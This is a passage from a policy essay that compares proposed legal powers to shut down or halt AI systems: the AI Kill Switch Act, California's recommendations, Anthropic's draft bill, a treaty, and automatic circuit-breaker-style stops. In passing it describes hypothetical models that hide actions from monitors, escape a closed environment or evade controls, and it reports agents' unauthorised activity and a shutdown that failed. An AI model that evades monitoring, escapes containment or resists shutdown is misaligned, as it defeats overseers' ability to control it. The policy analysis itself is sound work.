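Once issued, an order is hard to overturn. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Official inaction therefore favours the company before an order is issued but keeps the shutdown in place afterwards.

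A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That is about 11% of Anthropic's average daily sales from July to September 2026 (about $185 million) and 18% of OpenAI's (about $109 million). A company that thought it was about to win a race might be willing to pay. But it probably could not keep defying the order for long, because the department can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and few executives would defy a judge.

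The bill does not require shutdown drills. The standards for shutting a system down would be voluntary, and the department would have to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of finding it, so a failure like that of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September might carry no penalty. This leniency could make companies more willing to look for faults and admit them, but it gives them little reason to look. Freedom of information laws would not apply to what companies tell the department in confidence, so customers could keep trusting a switch that officials knew was faulty.

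### A dangerous model that has harmed nobody

Suppose a company is halfway through training a model and has used more than $100 million worth of computing. Its testers find that the model can design a virus more dangerous than any in nature, and they expect further training to make it better at this. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and it has harmed no one.

The company is covered because of the products it already sells, and its unfinished model is probably covered too. But there has been no covered incident. Nobody has died, the model has not resisted an instruction, and all the evidence of danger comes from structured testing. The Secretary therefore could not order anything, however alarming the test results.

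Suppose the model also hides some of its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary research. That is a covered incident, so the Secretary may act. But the actions listed in the bill concern running systems and their users, not training. The Secretary could argue that because an order "may include" those actions, it is not limited to them. An order to stop running the model would in practice interrupt reinforcement learning, which requires the model to run, but pre-training could continue. The company would presumably contest any wider order in court.

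The bill is thus closer to a power to recall a product than to the halt MIRI wants. It could still be useful, since the model that causes trouble may well be one already deployed. But a voter who heard that Congress had passed a "kill switch" would probably assume it covered the virus example.

### Other American proposals

An earlier Californian bill would have applied at an earlier stage of a model's development. According to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, before developers started training a model, they would have had to build in the ability to carry out a prompt, full shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and revived parts of it two years later, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

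The revival began with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. It gave officials two months to advise on whether the state could require an off switch, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works. Ongoing verification would be closer to a drill requirement than anything in the federal bill. But the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving such organisations, so there may be no approved organisation to verify a switch before then.

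*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises advice that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The advice also recommends independent testing during training and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

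In Congress, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act a day after California's recommendations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for companies' risk officers, objects that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" is a measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret it under pressure. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

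Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a more exact trigger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this bill would let the government act before harm occurs, but it concerns a model's release or use. A model confined to a laboratory may also pose no imminent risk.

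In his November essay, Dario Amodei suggests a different kind of rule, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply without anyone having to show that the model was dangerous, and it would cover use inside the company, which rules about release do not. OpenAI's Sarah Friar has dismissed the worry that slower releases of the newest technology would hurt its business, according to The Express Tribune's *California moves to create AI 'kill switch'* (2026), so companies could probably afford such a wait. But 90 days is only about a sixth of the 17.2 months of safety research that Gan's main scenario requires. An official would have to decide to extend the wait, and would face the same pressures as one deciding on a halt.

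MIRI's draft treaty goes furthest. It bans training above a set amount of computing from the start, rather than creating a power to halt training later. Governments would face the hard decision when they signed, and again whenever one of them was tempted to leave.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who acts | Optional or automatic | The model in the virus example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | Optional | No power to stop it |
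| California's recommendations | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | State officials | Optional | Possible, if test results count as an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act outline | A serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Optional | Doubtful, since the danger may not be immediate |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk above set limits | Federal government | Optional | Might block its release, but not its training |
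| Amodei's wait | A much stronger model | The company, by law | Automatic, for 60 to 90 days | Training continues, but use in building a successor must wait |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above a computing limit | Member states | Automatic | Banned from the start, if above the limit |

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training. That power could cover the virus example, but an official would again have to decide to use it.

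### Why Britain said no

Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, 2026). Their proposal would have let the government close data centres as a last resort. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). Ministers argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available abroad or someone developed it elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

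This is a good argument against expecting one country to stop AI development, especially a country that hosts few of the leading developers. It is much weaker against a power to stop a system that is running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals. It also does not excuse the United States, because American officials can reach most of the leading developers directly.

The refusal did avoid false reassurance, since nobody relies on a switch that the government says it does not have. In October ministers instead proposed powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that the stated aim was to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules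 would follow after consultation. If the government uses these powers, it may learn that a model is dangerous but have no legal means of stopping it.

### Automatic stops

Most of these proposals leave the decision to an official, who may hesitate. An automatic trigger would avoid that. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants already have systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which are a better test of whether automatic stops stay in place when a lot of money is at stake.

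In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below its previous close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute stops do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the 7% rule stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. No minister had to approve the stops, and no exchange stayed open to win business from the others. The stops happened as planned and trading resumed each time. They did not end the panic, and the index still closed 12% down on the 16th.

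China had a worse experience with its stock market circuit breaker, which closed the market early twice within four trading days of its introduction in January 2016. Many observers thought traders were rushing to sell before the limit stopped them. The regulator suspended the rule that week. AI companies might likewise hurry to finish a training run before the conditions for a halt were met, and a legislature could suspend an automatic halt as soon as it became painful.

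Even the American success is only modest evidence for an automatic AI halt. Everyone can see a share index, it changes by the second, and nobody disputes its value, but it took judgement to decide whether Anthropic had doubled the pace of AI progress. A 15-minute trading halt also costs little, and traders know exactly when it will end.

The amount of computing used in a training run is the closest AI equivalent to a share index as a trigger for a halt, because inspectors can measure it. However, better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computing needed to produce a dangerous model. Some events would also be clear triggers for a short stop, such as a model escaping a closed environment or a shutdown instruction failing. A rule could require the company to stop the work involved for a week and let officials decide on any longer halt.

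### Permission that runs out

A law could also make training stop by default. A company would need a permit to train a frontier model, and the permit would expire after, say, 90 days unless an official renewed it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company carries on if a nervous official does nothing. With an expiring permit, someone would have to sign a statement that training is safe enough to continue, and would be blamed if it wasn't.

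Renewal can easily become a formality. A US national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. Officials under pressure from a large industry would probably get into the same habit of renewing every 90 days. Routine renewal would be harder if the law required a new assessment by an outside evaluator each time and made the result public.

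Another obstacle is a rule in the US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. A licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is considering a timely application to renew it. Unless Congress overrode this rule, an official could let training continue by leaving the application unanswered.

### Drills and an independent decision-maker

Drills would help with both problems, if someone publishes the results. People would learn from a failed drill not to rely on the switch, and customers would learn from a successful one which services they need to be able to run without AI. Bureau of AI advises companies to record how they can disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks, and then to rehearse the shutdown. The stock exchanges' rules similarly require regular industry-wide tests of their circuit breakers.

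Drills that test only the equipment reveal little about resolve. The Swiss had rehearsed parts of their plan for Credit Suisse and still chose the merger. An exercise for AI should include deciding whether to use the off switch. Officials could be given ambiguous test results, a company's objections, a warning about China and a day to decide. They would at least learn what evidence they would want, and could ask for it before a real incident. Feldgoise and colleagues list other things officials would need to know, including where the incident is coming from, who controls the means of stopping it and how to check that it has stopped.

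It also matters who decides. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, and in September 2026 he ruled out putting brakes on AI. A regulator with a fixed term and no responsibility for economic growth would be freer to act. In Anthropic's draft, the evaluators are independent, but the companies they evaluate may pay them if the payment does not depend on the results. According to The Express Tribune, Kristian Kersting, a German professor of AI, had raised a related objection to Amodei's September proposals, saying it is "no longer genuine regulation" if a few large companies define danger and choose their own inspectors.

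California could be a second decision-maker that the president does not control. If federal and state officials would each act in 40% of real emergencies, and their decisions were independent, at least one would act in 64%. But the decisions would not be fully independent, because the officials would see much of the same evidence. California also has more to lose than most states, since by its own count it is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, which could remove California as a second decision-maker.

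### Keeping other precautions compulsory

None of these changes would stop legislators from treating a switch as a substitute for safety rules. The simplest remedy is to pass both together and keep both. In the simple model of complacency, even an unreliable switch is worth having if other rules keep the danger from rising much.

California's recommendations and the SAFE AI Act outline combine emergency powers with everyday duties, such as safety standards and incident reports. The revised FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would add penalties related to near misses, according to Bureau of AI. The AI Kill Switch Act contains little besides the switch and incident reporting. It does not weaken any existing rule, but a legislator could vote for it and feel that nothing more was needed. Adding a clause stating that the ability to shut a system down does not satisfy any other safety duty would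 have no downside and would make that position harder to defend. The clause could not stop a later Congress from repealing those duties or cutting the budget of the agency that enforces them.

### The case against a switch that trips easily

Nearly every remedy for weak resolve makes unnecessary stops more likely. Suppose companies carry out 100 large training runs a year and one is dangerous. A trigger that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones would stop 5.85 runs a year on average, about 85% of them harmless. Adding a second decision-maker with the same error rate would nearly double the share of harmless runs stopped, from 5% to almost 10%.

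Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each stop lasts. Suppose the dangerous run has a 10% chance of causing damage of 1,000, in the units used earlier, and a stop prevents it. The trigger then averts expected damage of 90 a year. If each stop lasts two weeks and costs 2, the total cost is about 12, far less than the damage averted. If each stop is a long halt that costs 200, the total is 1,170, thirteen times the benefit. A sensitive trigger makes sense for short stops, but a long halt needs much better evidence.

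The risk of abuse is a more serious objection than the risk of error. Frazier and Klaassen complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. This matters for the AI Kill Switch Act because its definition of loss of control covers any unintended goal that a system pursues outside testing, which could describe a large share of ordinary malfunctions. OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A Secretary could probably find a covered incident at most large AI companies and would be free to act against only those the president disliked. Some observers already suspected that the president's dislike of Anthropic was behind the June order against it.

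A trigger that is often met but seldom acted on also damages credibility, because companies would see repeated incidents pass without an order and conclude that none was coming. A narrower definition, together with a duty to publish a reasoned decision each time it was met, would make selective enforcement and inaction easier to spot. The bill requires orders to be proportionate and provides for court review, which offers some protection against abuse. But these safeguards apply only to orders, so no court would review a decision to leave a favoured company alone.

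Hostile outsiders could misuse a switch too. If chips needed regular permission from a central authority to keep working, a thief who stole the authority's keys, or a foreign state that blocked its messages, might be able to shut down services that hospitals depend on. Short shutdowns and tested backup systems would limit the damage. Splitting the keys between several bodies would make theft harder, but it would also let any one of them block a renewal, so a company might lose the use of its chips over a dispute unrelated to safety.
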